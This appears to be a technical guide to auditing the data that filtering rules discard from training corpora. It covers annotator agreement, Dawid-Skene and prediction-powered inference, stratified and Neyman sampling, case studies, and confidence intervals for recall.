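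Annotators can also discuss their disagreements, which is a good way to catch careless mistakes, such as missing the second half of a page, and to find unclear instructions. But the more senior or stubborn annotator may win the argument without being right. Discussion can also produce shared habits that never get written down, which is why Nakamura and colleagues avoided it. An auditor should save the original labels before any discussion, because agreement measured afterward is a poor measure of how reliable the annotators were.

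Clearer instructions may help more than any method of combining labels. For one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues wrote better definitions and added guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, although some of that may be because they were labelling the same texts a second time. Training also helps. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had people rate the educational value of 511 web documents from 0 to 5. In a pilot without training, some annotators partly misunderstood the task despite having written guidelines. After training, at least two of the three annotators gave the same score to 78.5% of the documents. The team used the majority score where there was one and averaged the three scores otherwise.

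### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene model (1979) instead estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their labels accordingly. It doesn't need to know the true labels. It alternates between two steps, described in *CrowdAgent* (2025). The first step uses each annotator's estimated error rates to calculate the probability that each item is good. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

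Suppose one annotator recognises 98% of good pages and 99% of bad ones, while two others are right only 70% of the time on either kind. They are judging a page drawn at random from the example pool, where 22% of documents are good. The careful annotator says the page is good and the other two say it is bad. A majority vote would reject it. The odds that it is good, however, are

(0.22/0.78) × (0.98/0.01) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 5.1

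which is a probability of about 84%, so the model would side with the careful annotator.

In simulations reported in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority votes. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. It shrank to about three points when no simulated annotators were adversarial, which is probably closer to an audit team's situation.

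Those simulations gave every annotator independent errors, as the model assumes. Real annotators often mislabel the same pages, and the model can then count a shared error as strong evidence. One safeguard is to include some items with trusted labels. *VGGSounder* (2025) does this with a subset of items that each had five independent annotations, which it uses to set the starting estimates of each annotator's error rates. Other models relax different assumptions. According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, and MACE is designed to detect annotators who answer at random.

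### Leaving some items undecided

Some pages aren't clearly good or bad, and forcing annotators to choose hides this ambiguity. An auditor can let annotators mark such pages as undecidable and then calculate the result twice, counting those pages first as bad and then as good. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds of this kind for any average based on labelled text.

Suppose annotators label 400 discarded pages and call 12 good, 372 bad and 16 undecidable. The false-omission rate is between 3% and 7%. If precision is 90%, recall is between 76.3% and 88.2%. If the kept sample also has undecidable pages, recall is lowest when those count as bad and the undecidable discarded pages count as good, and highest when the reverse is true.

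However, annotators may use the extra label to avoid hard decisions. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) tried a neutral label while building a test of factual errors in AI answers, but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. They then removed every answer on which two language models had disagreed about any claim, and kappa between human annotators rose from 0.797 to 0.922.

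Removing ambiguous questions is reasonable for a test, but an auditor can't remove disputed pages, because they are still in the pool and the rules still kept or discarded them. Removing them would make the labels look more reliable and leave only the easy cases in the audit.

### How often researchers check their labels

Published papers rarely give much detail about how they handled annotation quality or disagreement. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers in which people judged AI-generated text. Only 6% mentioned filtering out poor annotations, for instance with attention checks, and 22% described any quality-control procedure. About 30% explained how they settled disagreements, most commonly by majority vote, followed by averaging and reaching a consensus. Only 46% reported any agreement score.

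Some of the teams probably did more than they reported, so these figures may understate how careful they were. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention, however vague. They also point out that an agreement score doesn't show whether a task is subjective or was badly explained.

### When the majority shares the rule's bias

More labels will average out careless errors but won't resolve real differences of opinion, so the two need different treatment. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same annotators to label some pages again after a few weeks. They will often correct a careless error the second time, but should mostly repeat a considered opinion.

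Another clue is whether disagreements cluster on certain items. In the seven more reliable tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied, language models agreed with a human coder on about 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% of those where the two disagreed. Carelessness would have spread the disagreements more evenly. Ali and colleagues also looked at the few documents whose scores varied most and concluded that their educational value was a matter of opinion.

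When most annotators share a rule's bias, their majority label can make the rule's false rejections look correct. For example, a word blocklist might reject a forum post in which a gay writer uses a reclaimed slur, an insult that its targets have adopted for themselves. Two of three annotators don't know this usage and label the post abusive, while the third knows it and labels the post good. The majority label is "bad", so the audit counts the false rejection as correct. The same thing can happen to a page written in a dialect that most of the annotators mistake for poor grammar.

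Adding more annotators with the same background makes this worse, because the majority becomes larger. Dawid-Skene can also make it worse, because if the third annotator keeps disagreeing with the other two on such pages, the model may estimate a high error rate for that annotator and give their labels less weight. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) allows annotators' error rates to differ between demographic groups in the data. That is more realistic, but if most annotators share the same misreading, estimating those rates still requires trusted labels.

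A simpler remedy is to have people from different backgrounds label the same pages and to report each group's results separately. Suppose that speakers of a dialect judge 40 of 400 discarded pages to be good, while other annotators accept only 16 of the 400. The false-omission rate is 10% by the first group's labels and 4% by the second's. If both groups put precision at 90%, recall is 69.2% for the first group and 84.9% for the second. A single pooled figure would hide that gap and depend on how many people the auditor hired from each group.

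Reporting both results doesn't settle which is right, but the rule's written purpose should help. If a rule is meant to remove unintelligible text, people who understand a page's dialect are better placed to judge whether the page is intelligible. But the auditor needs to know who the annotators were, and 29% of the papers Mei and colleagues read gave no demographic information about their annotators.

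### Language models as extra annotators

Language models can label far more pages than people can, and recent ones often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same instructions as their three human coders. In the seven more reliable tasks, the average alpha among the humans was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with the humans. In the other seven tasks, the average among the humans was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers did worse than the models in both groups of tasks.

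This result doesn't show that the models match trained experts, because the human coders were the three researchers themselves, who had no practice round. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Results also vary by task. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), the best model reached 79.9% agreement, compared with 79.2% between humans. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on evaluative language was too low for either human or model labels to be reliable, and recommended checking models on every new task.

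A model can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small models, well behind the current best, on a set of tweets, 43% of which were hate speech. One model, Zephyr, estimated the share at exactly 43%, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. If only 5% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have produced an estimate of 26%. The other two models wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. An auditor who used either of those models to check a blocklist's discards would probably conclude that the blocklist was working well.

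Combining labels from several models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models using the Dawid-Skene method, with starting estimates set from 400 human labels. The method still assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on much of the same text.

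### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses many model labels without requiring the model to be accurate. The model labels a large sample, and both the model and people label a small random one. The difference between model and human labels on the small sample shows how far off the model is on average. The auditor subtracts this difference from the model's result on the large sample.

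Suppose a model labels 12% of 20,000 discarded pages as good. People label another 500 pages, drawn at random from the same discard set, and mark 27 of them as good, or 5.4%. The model labels 62 of those 500 as good, or 12.4%. The model's rate is therefore 7 percentage points too high, and subtracting 7 points from the original 12% gives a corrected estimate of 5%.

This basic version can be less precise than the human labels alone. If the model and the people both called 25 of the 500 pages good, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the human labels. The model wrongly calls so many pages good that correcting for these errors adds more noise than its extra labels remove.

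The solution is to give the model less weight. A later version of the method adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (model rate on the large sample − model rate on the small sample)

With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 5.4% + 0.4 × (12.0% − 12.4%), or about 5.2%, and the standard error falls to 0.83 points. Without the model, people would have had to label about 750 pages to get the same precision. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the model is biased, though a poor model saves less human work.

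In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples even the basic version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than a Rogan-Gladen correction of the model's labels. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered estimates become biased if the pages that people label differ from the rest, whereas Rogan-Gladen can avoid this bias as long as the model's error rates stay the same. Their objection matters when researchers have to reuse old labels. An auditor can usually avoid the problem by choosing pages for human labelling at random from the kept set and, separately, from the discard set. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions of the method for stratified samples and for cases where people label more of the items the model is unsure about.

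The method removes the model's bias relative to the human annotators but doesn't correct the annotators' own errors. If they recognise only 95% of good pages and 95% of bad ones, the estimate for the example's discard set will settle at 9.5%, however many pages the model labels.

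## Choosing which rejected items to inspect

The audits in the earlier examples drew a simple random sample of the discards, in which every page has the same chance of selection. This is usually the right way to start because it requires no knowledge of the rules. In the running example, labeling 600 of the 800,000 discards would turn up about 30 good pages. That gives an estimate of 40,000 good pages lost, with a standard error of about 7,120.

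If the auditor reads only 20 of these discards, there is a 36% chance that none of them is good. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that such a result looks like perfect recall, which gives people who evaluate their own search systems a perverse incentive to keep the sample small.

Even a sample of 600 leaves a lot out. Suppose three rules produced the discards and each page counts under the first rule it failed.

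| Rule | Pages discarded | Share good | Good pages lost | Expected in a random 600 | Of those, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 50,000 | 30% | 15,000 | 38 | 11 |
| Length | 500,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 375 | 4 |
| Punctuation | 250,000 | 8% | 20,000 | 187 | 15 |
| All | 800,000 | 5% | 40,000 | 600 | 30 |

The blocklist accounts for a sixteenth of the discards and more than a third of the good pages lost, but the sample contains only about 38 of the pages it discarded. With so few, the auditor could conclude little more than that between 15% and 45% of the blocklist's discards are good. The auditor also uses more than half of the labelling time on pages that failed the length test, nearly all of which are junk.

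A random sample can miss small groups entirely. If 800 of the discards are in one minority language, a sample of 600 has a 55% chance of including none of them.

### Dividing the discards into strata

The alternative is to divide the discard set into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. The auditor then decides how many pages to read from each group instead of leaving it to chance. Stratifying is most useful when the share of good pages differs a lot between groups.

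The natural first choice is to stratify rejected pages by the rule that rejected them. A page may fail several rules, so the auditor needs a way to assign it to exactly one stratum, such as using the first rule that rejected it. Another way is to give each combination of rules its own stratum. Webber describes a similar approach in an evaluation of legal search systems, which stratified documents by the combination of systems that had retrieved them. The number of combinations doubles with each added rule, so this suits a handful of rules better than twenty.

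Distance from the threshold also often helps the auditor choose which pages to inspect. A page of 48 words narrowly fails a 50-word minimum and is more likely to be worth keeping than a page of three words. Suppose 50,000 of the 500,000 pages rejected for length have at least 30 words, and 8% of these are good, compared with 0.2% of the shorter ones. Then a tenth of the stratum contains 4,000 of its about 5,000 good pages, and the auditor can read more pages from that tenth.

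The good pages a rule rejects aren't always near its threshold. C4 rejects any page with even one curly bracket, and the pages with the most brackets, which are furthest from that limit, may well be the best programming tutorials. The auditor should sample some rejected pages at every distance from the threshold.

Strata based on source, language or topic can reveal losses that nobody thought to connect with a rule, but the number of strata grows quickly. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page lists more than 1,800 languages for the corpus, so reading 30 discards in each would take more than 54,000 labels. Even three rules, two distance bands and ten languages make 60 strata, and 600 labels would allow only ten pages in each, which is too few to say much about any of them. It is better to split a stratum only where there is reason to expect a difference, and to combine the rest.

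A model's guess about each page can also define strata. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested this on image classifiers, grouping images by the predicted chance that the classifier was right. For an equally precise estimate, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on one set of images and about a fifth as many on another, but it saved none on a third. The savings depended on how well the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones.

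An auditor could do the equivalent by having a language model sort the discards into "probably good", "unclear" and "probably junk", then having people label a sample of each. Prediction-powered inference instead averages the model's guesses and corrects that average using the human labels. Fogliato and colleagues found that once the samples were stratified, this correction performed about as well as the plain stratified estimate, so an auditor who has already stratified by the model's guesses may gain little by adding it.

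### Logging the reason and keeping the text

Auditors can inspect rejected pages only if the pipeline keeps a record of them. For each page, the pipeline should log the rule that rejected it, the value the rule measured, the source and the language, and should save the text exactly as the rule processed it. Re-extracting a page later with newer software may produce different text, which the rule might not have rejected.

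Existing tools can do much of this. FineWeb2's pipeline stores removed documents separately, each with a reason. LeMoussel's forum thread about the French part of the corpus, *Clarification on data deletion rules*, gives the example "duplicated_6_n_grams", which marks a page with too many repeated six-word sequences. NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's software for preparing training data, can also save the value measured for each rule. NVIDIA's *Classifier and Heuristic Quality Filtering* gives the example of a rule that requires at least 80 words and records each document's word count. Saving these values is optional, according to NVIDIA's *Quality Assessment and Filtering*, but a team that doesn't save them has to measure everything again before it can stratify by distance from the threshold.

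Storing every rejected document may be too expensive for the largest pools. Olmo 3's rules and English filter, for example, removed about 214 billion documents. A pipeline could instead keep each rejected document with a probability of, say, one in 10,000, and only count the rest by rule, distance band and language. For Olmo 3, that would leave about 21 million documents to sample from. The pipeline could keep a larger fraction of rare groups, but the log would then need to include the probability used for each group so that the auditor can scale the results back up.

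### The stratified estimator

Write N for the number of discards and N_h for the number in stratum h. If annotators label n_h pages from that stratum and find g_h good ones, then

false-omission rate = sum over all strata of (N_h / N) × (g_h / n_h)

The estimate is the average of the strata's rates of good documents, weighted by each stratum's share of the discard set. In the example, this is 6.25% × 30% + 62.5% × 1% + 31.25% × 8% = 5%, or 40,000 of the 800,000 discarded documents.

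The weights serve the same purpose as the scaling in the Begg and Greenes correction. If annotators labeled 98 blocklist pages, 212 length pages and 290 punctuation pages, they would find about 55 good pages among the 600. This unweighted rate of 9.1% is nearly double the true rate.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) sampled documents at unequal rates to check how software had edited them to hide people's race. Of the 4,879 documents, 2,081 were short, with fewer than 250 words. The study selected each short document with a probability of about 3.8% and each long one with a probability of about 0.7%, so each short document in the sample stood for about 26 and each long one for about 140. Because it decided on each document independently, the sample contained 78 short and 25 long documents rather than the intended 80 and 20. The same method suits a pipeline that must decide whether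 to save a page before anyone knows how many rejects there will be.

### Dividing the labels between strata

In the simplest plan, proportional allocation, the auditor reads the same fraction of every stratum. In the example that means 38 blocklist pages, 375 length pages and 187 punctuation pages, which is what a simple random sample would contain on average. Fixing these numbers still lowers the standard error of the total slightly, from about 7,120 to about 6,720, because a simple random sample might happen to include 26 blocklist pages or 49, and its estimate would rise or fall accordingly.

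Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934, gives the smallest standard error possible with a fixed number of labels. It makes each stratum's sample proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation, which for good-or-bad labels is

S_h = √(f_h × (1 − f_h))

where f_h is the share of good pages in the stratum. This standard deviation is largest when half of the pages are good and falls to zero when all or none are. If every page in a stratum is junk, one label is as informative as a thousand.

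| Rule | Pages | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Proportional sample | Neyman sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 50,000 | 0.458 | 22,900 | 38 | 98 |
| Length | 500,000 | 0.099 | 49,700 | 375 | 212 |
| Punctuation | 250,000 | 0.271 | 67,800 | 187 | 290 |
| Standard error of the total | | | | 6,720 | 5,740 |

To match 5,740 with a simple random sample, annotators would have to label about 920 pages instead of 600.

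This works because it moves labels to the strata where they reduce the variance most. The variance of the estimated total, which is the square of its standard error, is the sum of N_h² × S_h² / n_h over the strata, if the samples are small compared with the strata. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that one more label in stratum h reduces this sum by N_h² × S_h² / (n_h × (n_h + 1)). Under proportional allocation, one more blocklist label reduces the variance about 20 times as much as one more length label, so moving labels from length to blocklist lowers the variance. At 98, 212 and 290 labels, the three reductions are almost equal, and moving labels no longer helps.

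Splitting the length rejects at 30 words, as in the earlier example, would reduce the standard error further, from 5,740 to about 5,120, with the same 600 labels.

Some pages also take longer to judge than others. Morikawa and colleagues' adjustment is to divide each stratum's weight by the square root of the time it takes to label one page. If a page rejected for its punctuation takes four times as long to judge as a 20-word page, its stratum's weight should be halved.

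An auditor also has to divide the labels between the discard set and the kept set. Webber studied this split for a search that retrieved 500,000 of five million documents, with 5,000 labels available. Giving about 20% of the labels to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest came reasonably close to the most precise estimate of recall, whether the search was good or bad, but made precision harder to estimate accurately.

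### A minimum for every stratum

Neyman allocation minimises the error of one total, and it gives small groups very few labels. Suppose the auditor makes a separate stratum of 2,000 discarded pages in Welsh, 20% of which are good. It would get about three of the 600 labels. This would barely affect the accuracy of the total, but three labels are too few to tell whether the rules discard too many good Welsh pages.

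Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend setting a minimum number of labels for each stratum and deciding in advance which groups to report on. With a minimum of 50 labels, the rate for the Welsh pages would have a standard error of under six percentage points. Taking those labels from the other strata would raise the standard error of the overall total only slightly, from about 5,740 to about 6,000.

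### Guessing the rates from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the rates that the audit is supposed to measure. The usual solution is to label a small pilot sample from each stratum, use the pilot's rates to allocate the remaining labels, and include the pilot labels in the final result.

If 1% of length rejects are good, a pilot sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no good pages. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no more labels to that stratum, even though it holds 500,000 pages.

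Morikawa and colleagues simulated estimating a classifier's error rate on online comments, which they divided into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence. The true error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. With 2,000 labels, a plan based on a very small pilot had a mean squared error 15.7 times that of the ideal Neyman allocation. When every group got the same number of labels, the mean squared error was only 1.2 times the ideal.

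Their own method, TS-Neyman, chooses items to label one at a time. For each stratum, it draws a random but plausible standard deviation, from a wider range where it has few labels, and then picks the stratum where one more label would help most given those draws. An unlucky pilot therefore can't exclude a stratum permanently. In the same simulation, its error stayed within about 8% of the ideal. But the method assumes that each label arrives before the next choice, and Fogliato and colleagues point out that teams usually contract out annotation and have it done all at once.

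A rough correction is enough for most audits. The auditor can add one imaginary good page and one imaginary bad page to each pilot before calculating the rates. A pilot with no good pages out of 20 then counts as one out of 22, or 4.5%, which is far above the true 1%. If the other two guesses were exactly right, the auditor would read about 321 length pages instead of 212. The standard error would be about 6,100, still lower than under proportional allocation. Overestimating a rare rate wastes some labels, but estimating it as zero can leave thousands of good pages out of the total.

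### An audit of excluded research papers

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) screened 2,112 candidate papers for *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, their review of research on the data used to find security flaws in software. They screened the papers with keyword rules, a language model and their own judgement, and recorded every excluded paper and the reason for its exclusion.

The screening had been much too harsh. The team reviewed all 808 excluded papers again, without seeing the original reasons for exclusion, and restored 217 (26.9%). A second reader then checked 122 of the 591 papers still excluded. This sample was stratified across 41 categories of exclusion in proportion to their size, with at least two papers from each. Seven of the 122 were eligible.

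The raw rate is 5.7%, but sampling at least two papers from each category over-represented the small categories. Weighting by category size gives 4.5% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 8.4%). Nong and colleagues estimate that about 21 more eligible papers remain among the 469 that nobody reread.

The design is sound, but there were too many strata for 122 readings. Two papers from each of the 41 categories account for 82 of them. If neither of the two papers read in a category was eligible, that category adds nothing to the estimated variance, even if many of its other papers are eligible, so the interval may well be too narrow. Its lower end is also impossible, because 0.7% of 591 is about four papers and the reader had already found seven. Merging the 41 categories into eight or so would have allowed about 15 readings in each.

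### The Exclusion Ratchet

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied rules that raise an alert when a computer's logs contain something suspicious. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion so that the rule ignores something specific, such as a harmless program. They found that, over nine years, 1,642 revisions to a public collection of these rules added exclusions and 304 withdrew them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. They hypothesize that analysts review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. Curation rules can have the same problem, because a developer who never sees a discarded page has no reason to reconsider the rule that removed it.

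They found these revisions with a program and checked the program by labelling 120 revisions by hand. The program had flagged 60 of them as adding an exclusion, and the other 60 were unflagged revisions, 15 from each of four strata. The numbers in the table are uneven because later corrections to the program moved a few items between groups and the rater left some undecided.

| Unflagged revisions | Number | Decided by the rater | Found to be misses | Estimated misses |
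|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the exclusions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusions rewritten, no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Exclusions reduced | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule widened, with an exclusion to match | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

The rewritten exclusions account for 118 of the 133 estimated misses, or 89%. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran expected misses there because the program counts exclusions and can't detect a revision that swaps one for another. A simple random sample of 60 unflagged revisions would have included only about three rewrites and might easily have missed the problem.

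But the 89% depends heavily on the first row. If the rater had found one miss among those 13 revisions, the estimated number of misses in that stratum would have been about 451 instead of zero. The share from rewrites would have fallen to about 20%, and the program's estimated recall from 91% to about 70%. Equal samples put too few labels in the largest stratum. Neyman allocation would have assigned it about 43 of the 60 labels, even with a guessed miss rate of only 1% there.

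The rater also couldn't decide 27 of the 120 items (22.5%) from the text of the revision alone. These made up 19 of the 54 unflagged revisions but only 8 of the 66 flagged ones. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran left them out of the calculation, which assumes the undecided items contain misses at the same rate as the others. An audit of discarded pages could have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to report upper and lower bounds.

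### Searching for errors on purpose

The samples described so far are probability samples, in which every page has a known chance of selection. An auditor can also look for mistakes directly, for example by searching the blocklist's discards for medical terms or by reading the rejects that a language model rates most highly. This is often the fastest way to find a fault. Nong and colleagues suspected that their software had sorted papers into the wrong types, so they searched all the included papers for datasets of written reasoning about security flaws. They had only one before the search, which found six that the software had put under other types.

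Such a search can show that a rule makes a certain kind of mistake and supply examples for fixing it, but it can't show how common the mistake is, because pages chosen for looking promising don't represent the rest of the discards. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because any good pages may use words other than the ones searched for.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran picked out 657 broad exclusions that an attacker could exploit without special access, from 5,336 that name a file or folder. They recommend reviewing these first but don't claim that they are wrong, since that depends on the computers where the rule runs. Nong and colleagues also chose 111 papers to study in depth for their importance, and say this selection is wrong for estimating an average across the field.

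An auditor can combine both methods by treating the search results as a stratum. Suppose that 4,000 of the 50,000 blocklist discards contain medical terms. Annotators label one random sample from those pages and another from the remaining 46,000. If 75% of the first group and 26% of the second are good, the stratified estimate is again about 15,000 good pages. Good pages that the search missed can still be selected, and the auditor also gets a separate rate for the pages with medical terms. Pages that someone picked by hand before the random draw can go into the file of examples, but they shouldn't count towards either rate unless the draw also selects them.

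## Computing recall and its uncertainty

Recall is a ratio of two estimated totals, the good items kept (G₁) and the good items discarded (G₀):

recall = G₁ / (G₁ + G₀)

Suppose annotators label 400 random pages from the kept set of the running example and find that 360, or 90%, are good. The estimate of G₁ is then 180,000. They also label 600 discarded pages, divided among the three strata by Neyman allocation, and from these labels estimate G₀ to be 40,000. Estimated recall is 180,000/220,000, or 81.8%.

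A different sample of 1,000 pages would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error is 3,000 for G₁ and 5,740 for G₀. The figure for G₁ comes from the 90%, which has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

### The delta method

The delta method, also called propagation of error, is the usual way to turn these two errors into a standard error for recall. It measures how much recall changes when each total changes slightly.

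One more good page in the kept set raises recall by G₀/(G₁ + G₀)², and one more in the discard set lowers it by G₁/(G₁ + G₀)². In the example, 1,000 extra good pages in the kept set would raise recall by 0.08 percentage points, while 1,000 extra in the discard set would lower it by 0.37 points. An error of 3,000 in G₁ therefore moves recall by about 0.25 points, and an error of 5,740 in G₀ moves it by about 2.13 points. Because the two samples are independent, the squares of these effects add up:

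SE(recall) = √(G₀² × SE₁² + G₁² × SE₀²) / (G₁ + G₀)²

where SE₁ and SE₀ are the standard errors of the two totals. The result is √(0.25² + 2.13²), or 2.15 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.2 points, so the interval runs from 77.6% to 86.0%. If many auditors each drew their own samples in this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true recall.

About 99% of the variance comes from the discard set. Doubling the labels on the kept set to 800 would leave the margin at 4.2 points, but doubling those on the discard set to 1,200 would cut it to 3.0.

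The relative error of G₀ depends more on how many good discards the annotators find than on how many pages they read. In a simple random sample where good discards are fairly rare, it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number found. Finding 30 good pages gives a relative error of about 18%, and finding 120 halves it.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws pages one at a time. A similar assumption fails in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which measures how many planted errors AI reviewers detect in research papers. A reviewer that catches one error in a paper is more likely to catch the others, so treating every error as a separate test would make recall look more precise than it is. The study instead draws whole papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes recall. It does this 5,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

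An auditor who saves time by picking 60 websites and reading ten rejected pages from each should resample whole websites in the same way. If the correlation between pages on the same site were 0.2, the margin in the example would be about 7 points instead of 4.2.

### Weighting the samples back to the pool

As with the Begg and Greenes correction, the auditor has to scale each sample up to the size of the set it came from. Without that step, recall in the example would be 87%, because the annotators would find 360 good pages in the kept sample and only about 55 in the discarded sample.

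The first filtering stage of *RARE* shows which results change with weighting. In that stage, a model filtered single factual statements from financial reports, patents and legal codes. The researchers checked 120 statements that the model rejected and 120 that it accepted, and found 51 false rejections and 8 false acceptances.

The model passed 56.9% of all statements, not exactly half, and this overall rate is needed to weight the sample. It combines the pass rates in an appendix (55.6% for finance, 57.5% for patents and 58.0% for law) with the number of statements from each source, which the appendix also gives.

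| Measure | In the sample | Weighted to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| False-omission rate | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Recall | 68.7% | 74.3% |
| Share of bad statements that the filter removed | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Share of all verdicts that were correct | 75.4% | 77.9% |

Precision and the false-omission rate don't change, because each describes statements that received the same verdict. The other three measures mix passed and failed statements, so they depend on how common each verdict is. If a filter with the same precision and false-omission rate had passed only 20% of statements, its recall would have been 35.4%, even though the sample of 240 would have looked the same.

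The weighted figures assume that error rates are similar across the three sources. The researchers sampled the sources equally, although law supplied only 23% of the statements, and they don't give counts for each source.

Recall for the second stage, which filtered questions, can't be weighted this way. *RARE* reports how often at least one of ten candidate questions survived (50.4%), but not what share of the candidates passed all the tests.

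The margin on the 74.3% is about 4.1 points, nearly the same as in the running example, with a quarter as many labels. Fewer labels were enough because false rejections were so common. The researchers found 51 in 120 discards.

Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, also labelled equal numbers from each side but weighted the results. Rezaee wrote a rule that used titles and abstracts to decide which papers to consider further for a literature review. The rule included 1,870 of 2,710 records and excluded 840. A reference rater, who could not see the rule's verdicts, judged 120 records from each group.

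The published percentages imply that 75 of the 120 included records were eligible, as were 11 of the 120 excluded ones. Scaling up gives

- included: 75/120 × 1,870 = about 1,169 eligible records
- excluded: 11/120 × 840 = 77 eligible records

The rule therefore excluded 77 of about 1,246 eligible records, or 6.2%, so its recall was 93.8%. Recall was 87.2% in the unweighted sample because that sample over-represented the excluded records. Weighting raised recall but lowered the share of ineligible records that the rule excluded, from 70.8% to 52.1%.

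The estimate of 77 lost records is based on only 11 that were found. Rezaee gives a 95% interval of 78.5% to 92.7% for recall in the sample, but this interval doesn't apply to the weighted estimate, which falls outside it. Applying the delta method on a scale that keeps recall below 100% gives an interval of roughly 90% to 96% for the weighted estimate, so the loss could plausibly be between 4% and 10%.

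### When good items are rare

If annotators read 300 random discards and find only junk, the estimate of G₀ and its standard error are both zero. Webber points out that the delta method then gives a recall of 100% with no margin of error, which can't be right.

A better approach is to find the largest share of good pages in the discards that could plausibly have produced such a sample. If a share f of the discards is good, the chance that 300 random ones include no good page is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so the discard set could still contain about 8,000 good pages. For other samples with no good pages, the upper limit on f is about 3 divided by the number of pages read, unless the sample is very small.

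The table shows these 95% limits for the example, taking the 180,000 good pages in the kept set as known.

| Random discards read, none of them good | Good pages that could remain | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 111,300 | 61.8% |
| 100 | 23,600 | 88.4% |
| 300 | 7,950 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,390 | 98.7% |

No other method could do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that labels from the kept set alone can't usefully bound how many good items were lost. They also proved that an audit able to rule out a loss of m good items needs a number of labels roughly proportional to D/m, where D is the size of the discard set. This holds even if the rules lost nothing and the auditor has labelled the entire kept set. For 95% confidence the number is about 3D/m, so to rule out a loss of 800 pages in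 the example, an auditor would have to label about 3,000 discarded pages and find that all of them are junk.

When relevant items are rare, recall can be low even if the missed items are a small share of the pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a pool in which 1% of the items are relevant. If an audit shows that the missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of the pool, recall could still be as low as 50%.

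Rarity also makes ordinary estimates expensive. When an auditor draws a simple random sample from the whole pool, only the good items in it carry information about recall, since each one shows whether the rules kept or rejected a good item. If the sample contains g good items, the margin is

1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / g)

This is largest when recall is 50%, and a margin of 5 points then requires about 385 good items. In the running example, where 22% of the pool is good, the auditor would need about 1,750 draws to find that many. If only 1% of the pool were good, the auditor would need about 38,500 draws, as Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) calculate in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*. They conclude that random sampling is too expensive for many legal and medical searches.

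The requirement is lower when recall is far from 50%. At 81.8% recall, about 229 good items are enough, but at 1% prevalence that still means 22,900 draws. Stratifying helps if the auditor has some idea where the good discards are. In the running example, 1,000 labels give a margin of 4.2 points with the stratified design, but would give 5.1 points if drawn from the whole pool.

### Webber's comparison of intervals

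The delta method can also give an inaccurate interval when annotators find a few good discards. The interval extends equally far above and below the estimated recall, but underestimating G₀ shifts the estimate more than overestimating it by the same amount. In the example, overestimating G₀ by 20,000 would lower the estimated recall by 6.8 points, and underestimating it by 20,000 would raise it by 8.2.

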